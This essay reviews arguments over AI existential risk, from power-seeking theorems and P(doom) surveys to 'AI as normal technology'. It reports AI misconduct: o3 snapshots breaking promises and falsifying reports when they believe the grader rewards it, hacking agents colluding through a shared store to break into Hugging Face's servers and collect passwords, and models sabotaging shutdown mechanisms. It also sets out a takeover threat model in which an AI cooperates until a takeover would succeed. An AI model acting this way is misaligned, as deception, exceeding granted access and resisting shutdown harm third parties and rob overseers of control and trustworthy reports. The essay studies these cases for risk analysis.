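Olle Häggström, a mathematician, defended the standard argument against Müller and Cannon in *AI, Orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon Instrumental vs General Intelligence Distinction* (2021). The natural defence is that an AI could reflect on its goal without being inclined to give it up. An AI whose goal is to count grains of sand could write an excellent essay on why counting sand is pointless and then keep counting. It would judge whether to change its goal by the standard it already has, which is the number of grains counted.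 On this view, Bostrom's sense of "intelligence" is enough for both premises, provided that it covers science, persuasion and the study of one's own mind.

That answers most of the objection, but people sometimes abandon a goal after thinking hard about it, and nobody has shown that a machine that learned from human writing never would. The paper is a good reason to say that a capable AI "may keep its goal" instead of "will keep its goal".

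### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to express instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the best possible plan. Suppose one action leads to a certain set of futures, and another leads to a matching set plus some extra ones. However the rewards are first assigned, shuffling them among the states in every possible way makes the second action the better choice at least as often as the first. In that sense, keeping options open is better for most goals. A switched-off machine has few futures, so staying on is also better for most goals.

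A small invented example shows the strength and limits of the result. An AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, keep working under human control, which leads to nine, or overpower its controllers, which opens up ninety more. Each outcome gets a random value between 0 and 1, so the AI's goal is random.

| Option | Outcomes it opens | Chance that the best outcome of all is here | Average value of the best outcome here |
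|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| Keep working under control | 9 | 9% | 0.90 |
| Overpower the controllers | 90 | 90% | 0.99 |

The third column shows that for nine in ten random goals, the best outcome is possible only after a takeover. But the last column shows that the AI gains little by taking over, because the best of the nine outcomes available without a takeover is already quite good. If a failed takeover ends in shutdown, then on these averages the attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above about 82 percent. The numbers of outcomes are also arbitrary. If the world after shutdown were described in more detail and counted as fifty outcomes instead of one, the AI in this model would be much more docile.

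The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) studied such decisions in *Instrumental Divergence*, also for an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He did not find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that the three biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. In the example above, the bias towards having more choices later favours a takeover, but the bias towards leaving less to chance counts against one.

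Thorstad discusses these results in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). He argues that much more argument is needed to get from a tendency to seek power to the disempowerment of humanity. An AI that chooses to keep running rather than be switched off seeks power in Turner's sense, even if it harms nobody.

Gallow and Thorstad are right about the mathematics, but most of the warnings never depended on it. MIRI expects companies to train AI on long and difficult tasks, for which money, computers and access are useful, rather than to pick its goals at random. The 82 percent threshold is also limited reassurance, because a strong AI may reach it even though a weak one doesn't. The same AI, with the same goal, could cooperate for years while a takeover would probably fail, and stop cooperating once it would probably work. Good behaviour from today's systems is therefore limited evidence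 of how more capable ones will behave.

### Does training pick goals at random?

Some of the warnings rely on counting the goals an AI could end up with. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a cautious version of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Many goals would give an AI reason to fake good behaviour during training, and comparatively few are what its makers wanted, so training seems more likely to produce a goal of the first kind.

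Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) rejected this argument in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* by showing that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion elsewhere. A network that has learned to label photographs as cats or dogs could label ten new ones in 1,024 ways, only one of which is entirely correct. For a thousand photographs, the number of wrong ways has more than three hundred digits. If training picked at random among all the rules that fit the old photographs, the network would do no better than chance on new ones. Real networks label most new photographs correctly because training is much more likely to produce some rules than others. A count of an AI's possible goals is therefore uninformative unless we know how likely training is to produce each one.

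This objection does defeat the naive version of the argument. A defender of the warnings can accept it and still ask which goals training favors. The photograph example is a poor guide to that question, because training penalizes a network for labeling cats wrongly but doesn't penalize an AI for having the wrong goals, as long as it behaves in training exactly as a well-meaning AI would.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a case of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do what the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, will reward. As long as both lead to the same behavior, nobody can tell these models apart by watching them, and more training of the same kind won't separate them.

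The researchers, at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore made the grader and the company's leaders disagree. They took four snapshots from a single training run of OpenAI's model o3, which included reinforcement learning but no safety training. They then trained two copies of each snapshot further on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, for instance, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and the leaders preferred double ones, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how an AI responded, so the copies had no example to imitate. The team then gave both copies the same programming tasks and checked whose preferences they followed.

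Later snapshots of the models sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

A test of honesty raised the stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could complete only by using it. This is how often it broke the promise:

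| Snapshot of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot had both the highest and the lowest rates of dishonesty among the four cases. Its rate of 87 percent was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so the larger change was the fall to 9 percent when it believed that honesty was rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. Such a model would do well in any safety test that it recognised as a test of honesty, but its score would be a poor guide to how it behaves when it isn't being graded.

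This partly supports Belrose and Pope. Training produced a predictable concern with marks, rather than a random goal or one as strange as counting sand. But that was still the wrong concern, and the model acted on it against what it believed the company's leaders wanted.

The experiment was limited to one run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and the effect was weaker on two of the four main sets of programming tests. Højmark and colleagues also point out that their method cannot distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, which is the kind MIRI fears most.

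They did find the same tendency elsewhere. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests. In one comparison, the grader's preferences shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had also trained to cheat, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

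### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw, and was supposed to have no contact with the others. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs may be impossible to break into that way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared software store.

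Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Two of them work for METR and the third is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents got into its servers and read private records.

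The agents' apparent motive was narrow. They had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that prove success in the exercises, but they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained a code improperly. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI was using no such scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes.

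An AI system sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a desire to help fellow agents in 21. These figures are rough because the investigators had little time to check them and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for their analysis.

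Of the 100 cases, 66 were also classified as showing a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. As instrumental convergence predicts, agents that wanted only to pass a test collected passwords and computing power.

The agents also understood what their makers wanted, unlike Pinker's brilliant imbecile. One noted that it had permission to attack only the practice server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally had an effect. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access, and the group dropped it. No agent tried to alert a human, and at most six seem to have considered it.

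By contrast, the agents did not consistently try to preserve themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from them. One agreed to a test after another agent asked whether it would accept "permadeath". Some hesitated, then gave in to group pressure. This behavior contradicts the prediction that every AI would cling to its existence, but Bostrom's theory can accommodate it, since an agent that thinks its own score is lost may serve its goal better through other agents.

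None of this reveals the agents' final goals. They may have wanted the mark, or to complete the task by any route, or to help their peers. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases. The agents may also have had no lasting goal. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

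### Kaplan's reading and the opposite one

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, dismissed the idea that AI systems will rise up and wipe out humanity as "complete and absolute nonsense" in an interview (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). He still thinks AI carries risks, and that agents are a more serious matter than chatbots.

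An unsigned reply beneath Kaplan's essay in the online magazine Persuasion applies this view to the break-in. The writer, evidently Kaplan, says that OpenAI removed the rules against hacking, put the system in a leaky enclosure and told it to hack, and it did. He argues that the real problem was the leak, and that looking for malevolent intentions treats a tool as a person.

Much of this is right. OpenAI deliberately switched off some of the safeguards against hacking for the test, the enclosure leaked, and the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. Nobody has found any sign of malice. But "told it to hack" leaves out the important fact that the instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program. A locksmith hired to open your safe has not merely followed instructions if he burgles the shop next door to find out how you will inspect his work, even if the shop's door was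 flimsy.

A reader in the same discussion gives the opposite interpretation. In this reader's view, OpenAI's instructions conflicted with its training, and OpenAI turned out to have trained the system to do something other than what it wanted. The reader expects such mismatches to get worse as AI does more of the work of training its successors. Another reader imagines a calculator wired to a gun and programmed to fire whenever the answer is 13. It would shoot a person who types 6 + 7, though it has no intentions and isn't clever at anything else. Kaplan's warning against treating machines as people doesn't apply to this version of the worry.

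In replies to readers of his newsletter, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes the goals that people assign to a machine from those of an evolved creature, which persist across situations and include its own survival. He gives the example of a chess engine, which pursues checkmate but has no preference about being switched off just before the winning move. He also says there is no evidence that the Hugging Face agents resisted shutdown. He thinks programmers should always be able to give an AI its objective on the condition that they can cancel it. But he concedes that an AI could learn to imitate self-preservation from human writing, and that in practice we might be unable to tell the imitation from the real thing.

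The chess engine is a weak comparison because nothing in its world corresponds to the off switch, whereas an agent with control of a computer can find the switch. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere. In the Hugging Face attack, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because some outside process ended their runs. They had no opportunity to resist. Some of the remaining agents found that their passwords no longer worked, and simply reported this to the board or waited.

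Boudry's conditional objectives are a sensible aim, but the ExploitGym instructions were conditional too. Under those instructions, any other route would count as failure, and the agents treated this rule as another obstacle.

### From bad behaviour to a drive for power

By December 2026, it is no longer disputed that AI agents can cheat, deceive and break into other people's systems while knowing that their makers would object. The dispute is over whether this behaviour comes from, or will grow into, a stable drive to take over. Such a drive would have to last from one task to the next, survive further training, and persist when people resist it.

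An AI could do terrible harm without a goal that outlasts its task. If agents will attack a company to pass an exam, more capable agents with a longer and more important task might attack a power grid for equally minor reasons. But people have a chance to recover if the AI's goal ends with the task, and hundreds of agents trying to pass separate exams are not yet working together against humanity. The evidence so far therefore raises the odds of serious accidents more than the odds of extinction.

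The case for a lasting drive would be much stronger if agents had kept access that no longer helped with their tests. The transcripts contain at least one case of the opposite. The agent that had organised much of the cheating sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's servers and the practice programs. When they found none, it appears to have lost interest in the attack.

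## Can anyone put a number on the risk?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, estimated on the social network X that there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She also gave the deadline as 2030, though Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036.

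The slip is easy to make because the figures people call P(doom) differ in what they predict, by when, and under what conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), collects the first three estimates below. Christiano's estimate comes from Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), and Pinker reports Alexander's own.

| Who | Estimate | Deadline and conditions |
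|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 50% | Shortly after AI reaches human level |
| Scott Alexander | 20% to 33% | None given |

Marcus Williams could hold his view and still think extinction unlikely if he expects governments to step in. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock makes vague forecasts testable by tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. But if a forecast of extinction were correct, nobody would be alive to check it. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called an estimate of 10 percent "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really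 knows how to make a sensible estimate.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith split the danger into six premises about what happens by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considered AI that makes plans, understands its situation, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power. The last two columns below are an invented test, using two readers whose probabilities differ from Carlsmith's by 15 percentage points on every premise (up to the limit of 100).

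| Premise | Carlsmith | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 25% | 55% |
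| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| **All six together** | **5%** | **0.8%** | **18%** |

Carlsmith's figure is the product 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.051. If an optimist lowers each probability by 15 points and a pessimist raises each by 15, capping the last at 100 percent, the pessimist's answer is about 23 times the optimist's, because the small differences multiply. Yet 15 points is a mild disagreement on questions like these, and it would be hard to prove that the third premise deserves 40 percent and not 55.

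Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps also lowers the estimate for cautious people. Anyone who hesitates to go above 90 percent on a single step will get no more than 59 percent after five steps, even if each step is close to certain. Carlsmith left out some routes to disaster, such as terrorists using AI-designed viruses.

He finished the report in April 2021 and raised his figure to above 10 percent in a note from May 2022. Doubling the result doesn't require a big change of mind, since raising only the two 40 percent estimates to 57 percent would be enough.

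A sympathetic reader might still prefer Carlsmith's six shaky numbers to a single one because they show the reasoning, and there is evidence for that view. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared Yann LeCun, who plays down the danger, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible, and found that both treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed on what AI could currently do. They differed over how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from failures. Readers can see that kind of disagreement in Carlsmith's list but not in a single P(doom) figure.

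### No reference class, no theory, no track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against these numbers in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate your chance of a car crash by counting crashes among similar drivers. AI has never wiped out a species like ours, so there are no similar cases to count. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike without such cases because they have well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of what advanced AI will do.

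That leaves personal judgement. Pinker calls P(doom) figures "moods with decimal points". We sometimes trust forecasters because they have a good record, but a good record on elections and wars is weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. You would need hundreds of similar cases to tell whether a forecaster who says 1 percent or one who says 0.01 percent is right.

This seems right about the precision, but it doesn't follow that all estimates are equally good. Someone who gives extinction a 99 percent chance must think nearly every one of Carlsmith's premises is close to certain, and someone who says one in a million must be extremely confident that at least one is false. Critics can ask either person to justify their estimate, and the lack of a reference class doesn't justify either one.

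The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the warnings unscientific in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), and asked what testable hypothesis they contained and what would falsify it. This is a strong objection to estimates of the probability of extinction, because ten years of survival would barely distinguish a high estimate from a low one. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10 percent while the other says 0.1 percent. If humanity survives to 2036, the first will have given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second 99.9 percent. By Bayes' rule, your trust in the first should fall only from 50 percent to 47.

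Parts of the argument can be tested much sooner. If Højmark and colleagues had found that more training did not make o3 more focused on its grader, that would have counted against the fear that training produces the wrong goals. Scientists also study the effects of a full-scale nuclear war piece by piece. Andreessen's charge does apply to anyone who treats bad behaviour by AI as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of concealment. It applies equally to a confident promise that AI will never get out of control, because nobody could refute that promise until it was too late.

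Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that tries to make the forecasts easier to check. According to Harford, it has AI forecasters predict smaller disasters as well, starting with a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe whether these happen, and may learn something about the larger risks. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Accurate forecasts of small disasters would still be only weak evidence that the forecasts of the large one are accurate.

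### What researchers say when asked

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* explains that respondents to the latest edition, from 2024, had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and Alexander reports that over half put the chance at 10 percent or more.

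The question's wording covers more than death. The 2023 edition asked 1,321 people the same question. The median answer was 5 percent, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of those answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so reporting only the median makes respondents appear to agree more than they did.

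Sceptics suspect that worried people are more likely to answer such surveys. In 2023 the organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 took part, and reported a response rate of 15 percent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers some good replies. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" and said nothing about risk, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 percent.

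That last result rules out one bias in the survey but also weakens the survey's authority. If people who can barely remember considering the subject give the same median as everyone else, the number probably doesn't come from expert knowledge.

A result in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, gives more reason for doubt. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked about all occupations becoming fully automatable, they gave an even chance by 2116. A machine that does every task better should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

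Estimates also depend on who is asked and which outcome they are asked about. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent, probably in part because worried people chose to attend. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and judged that 18 of them had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction, was enough to count as catastrophic.

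Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the human estimates. These don't amount to 241 more expert opinions, because the models learned from human writing, including published surveys. Kauk warns that their answers may convey a consensus that people don't have.

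Surveys of this kind measure what informed people say when asked for a number. Their answers refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried, and Alexander uses them to argue that the warnings are not a corporate plot, but they are poor evidence of the risk itself. Grace and her co-authors agreed that such predictions are not a "reliable guide to objective truth", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Researchers may give firmer answers to questions about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

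### The 2022 tournament

A forecasting tournament in 2022 was meant to improve on surveys by having experts and superforecasters debate the risk. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

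The superforecasters' record is now a weaker reason to prefer the lower number than it once seemed. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, which it did. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

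The superforecasters have since changed their expectations about AI progress. In a 2026 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years sooner than the median expert. None of this proves the experts right about extinction, because someone can correctly predict how fast AI improves and still be wrong about the risk of extinction.

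### When does the number matter?

Governments have to decide something, even if every estimate is bad. AI Impacts argues that a choice between rushing a technology and regulating it is already a bet on how large the benefits and harms will be. Refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the bet. If a government lets companies go ahead because nobody knows the risk, it acts as though the risk were low. (A drug regulator does the opposite, and keeps a medicine off the market until somebody has shown that it is safe.)

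A rough calculation with invented inputs shows which decisions need a good estimate of the extinction risk. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths. A safety test that delays AI by a week would then lead to about 400,000 deaths, and a ten-year halt would lead to 200 million. Suppose also that the test removes a twentieth of the extinction risk and the halt removes half. The expected number of lives saved is the probability of extinction, times the share of the risk removed, times eight billion people. The table gives the lives saved minus the lives lost to delay.

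| Probability of extinction | One-week test | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −0.4 million | −200 million |
| 0.8% | +3 million | −168 million |
| 5% | +20 million | 0 |
| 10% | +40 million | +200 million |
| 18% | +72 million | +520 million |

The test is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1 percent. Carlsmith, both invented readers and the median superforecaster would all approve it, so they don't need to agree on the probability first. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which make sense across a wide range of estimates.

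The case for the halt, however, depends on which estimate is right. The halt breaks even at a risk of exactly 5 percent, Carlsmith's original figure, and looks clearly right at his revised one. Because the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question, both supporters and opponents of the halt are betting on whether the risk is above or below 5 percent.

P(doom) is not the only uncertain number in the calculation. If the halt removed a fifth of the risk instead of half, perhaps because some countries cheated, the break-even point would rise to 12.5 percent. If AI would prevent only 2 million deaths a year, the break-even point would fall to 0.5 percent. People who argue for or against a halt should justify these figures as much as their P(doom).

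In the table, the loss from extinction is also limited to eight billion lives. Adding the generations who would never be born can make the loss so large that even a tiny probability justifies almost any sacrifice, and the estimate of that probability then makes very little difference. A successionist might instead count the loss as smaller, arguing that machines would carry on whatever mattered about us, and so accept Irving's 50 percent while opposing a halt. But that argument depends on how likely the machines' future is to be good, and there is also no reference class, tested theory or track record for estimating that.

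## Can AI be handled like earlier technologies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think P(doom) figures are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they advise governments to treat AI as the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet. Those technologies changed nearly everything, but over decades, and people stayed in charge of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI and think it will need neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough.

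The word "normal" has misled some readers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that it did not mean AI was dull or its effects predictable. Most observers failed to foresee the harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people expected had not happened. The paper also accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so the failure of many predictions that AI would stall does not undermine its position.

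### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide what people tend to call "AI progress" into invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is people's decision to use those products. In his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the AI code editor as an example of a product, and individuals making simple apps with it as an example of early adoption. A breakthrough can speed up invention overnight but have little effect on innovation or adoption.

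Their main precedent is electricity. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they rearranged the whole building around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Nobody knew in advance how to do this, so each industry had to experiment.

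Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data and vice versa, but this took more than two decades because companies couldn't let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor see a milder version of the problem with agents that book travel or answer customers. They have since helped to write a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy (summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An agent that is right 90% of the time still needs supervision if nobody can tell when it is wrong.

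### Power comes from deployment

MIRI reasons from an AI's intelligence to its control of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor add a step between the two, in which the AI gains power, meaning the ability to change its environment. Our ancestors had much the same brains as we do, but we can alter the climate because we have better knowledge and tools. On this view, people lose control only if a capable AI acquires power and then uses it against them. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing AI from acquiring power. They say that people who fear superintelligence have largely given up on this, and so rely on alignment to prevent AI from using its power against people.

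Companies already do some of this out of self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its makers would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. For systems that pass such trials, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls from other branches of engineering, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and access only to what the task requires. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it.

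This gives people time and many places to intervene, but it assumes that good behaviour on small tasks predicts good behaviour on large ones. The version of o3 that kept its promises mainly when it believed honesty would raise its score would have done well in a probationary period. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deception. That is reasonable while the detectors keep up with the models, but it makes their case depend more on alignment research than they suggest.

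They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is especially important because human supervision would be a weak safeguard if an AI could talk its supervisors into almost anything.

If they are right that machines gain power only where people give it to them, then replacing humans is a choice, and successionists have to persuade people to make it.

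### Adoption by the end of 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

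Four years after ChatGPT appeared, the adoption of generative AI looks much like electrification. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking it up "in the most normal way imaginable". In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs, though he disagrees with them about the dangers. The Census figure probably understates how much of the economy uses AI, because a survey of businesses can count a corner shop the same as a bank, but McKinsey's figure is harder to dismiss.

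The AI Futures Project disputes the conclusions drawn from such figures. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, the first being that advanced AI "once it exists, will be slow to diffuse". That claim is about future AI, while the surveys describe tools that workers have to learn to use. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around itself, an AI able to do a whole job might also write the missing software, interview staff about what they know but never wrote down, and train its own replacements. Nothing in the Census or McKinsey figures suggests that this is happening, but they can't rule it out for systems that nobody has built.

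*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but calls it a "non sequitur" to conclude from this that AI is continuous with past technologies. A slow change and an accelerating one can look the same in their early years.

People can doubt that there will be decades to adapt without expecting an imminent intelligence explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast episode by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, only fourteen years after the episode, and factories took much longer than that to benefit from electricity.

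### Dangers that don't wait for customers

The average business is also a poor guide to whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because the companies best placed to make AI dangerous are among its fastest adopters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

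Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a very capable model that stays in a laboratory has no control over a hospital. They conclude that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

July's break-in at Hugging Face is hard to fit into that sentence, because the agents did their damage during a test, with no customer involved. If the test counts as a deployment, so does anything a laboratory does internally, and the caution of hospitals and banks no longer gives anyone more time. The incident fits their advice about limiting access much better, because tighter isolation could have stopped it.

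Human attackers don't have to wait either. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, writes that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work against roughly thirty targets. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

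Competition could also weaken safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies often race to the bottom on safety, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers once did, but they observe that regulation ended such races by making companies pay for the harm. Among self-driving car firms, the cautious Waymo did best, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that social media went worse, because social harms are hard to trace to one company's product. They also concede that if a person must approve every action an AI takes, the usual result is that the person rubber-stamps them or the company loses to a less careful competitor.

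Cars are a favourable example because a crash is public and it is obvious who caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, saying it needs a study of its own. This is a large omission because the extinction in *AI 2027* begins with military use, and regulators cannot revoke an army's permission to use AI.

### Many defences or few owners?

Non-proliferation means limiting how many people and organisations have powerful AI, through export controls, licences, or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Resilience means building many defences that limit harm. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, partly because an AI often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but a spam filter, a secure browser and a trained employee can each stop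 the fraud.

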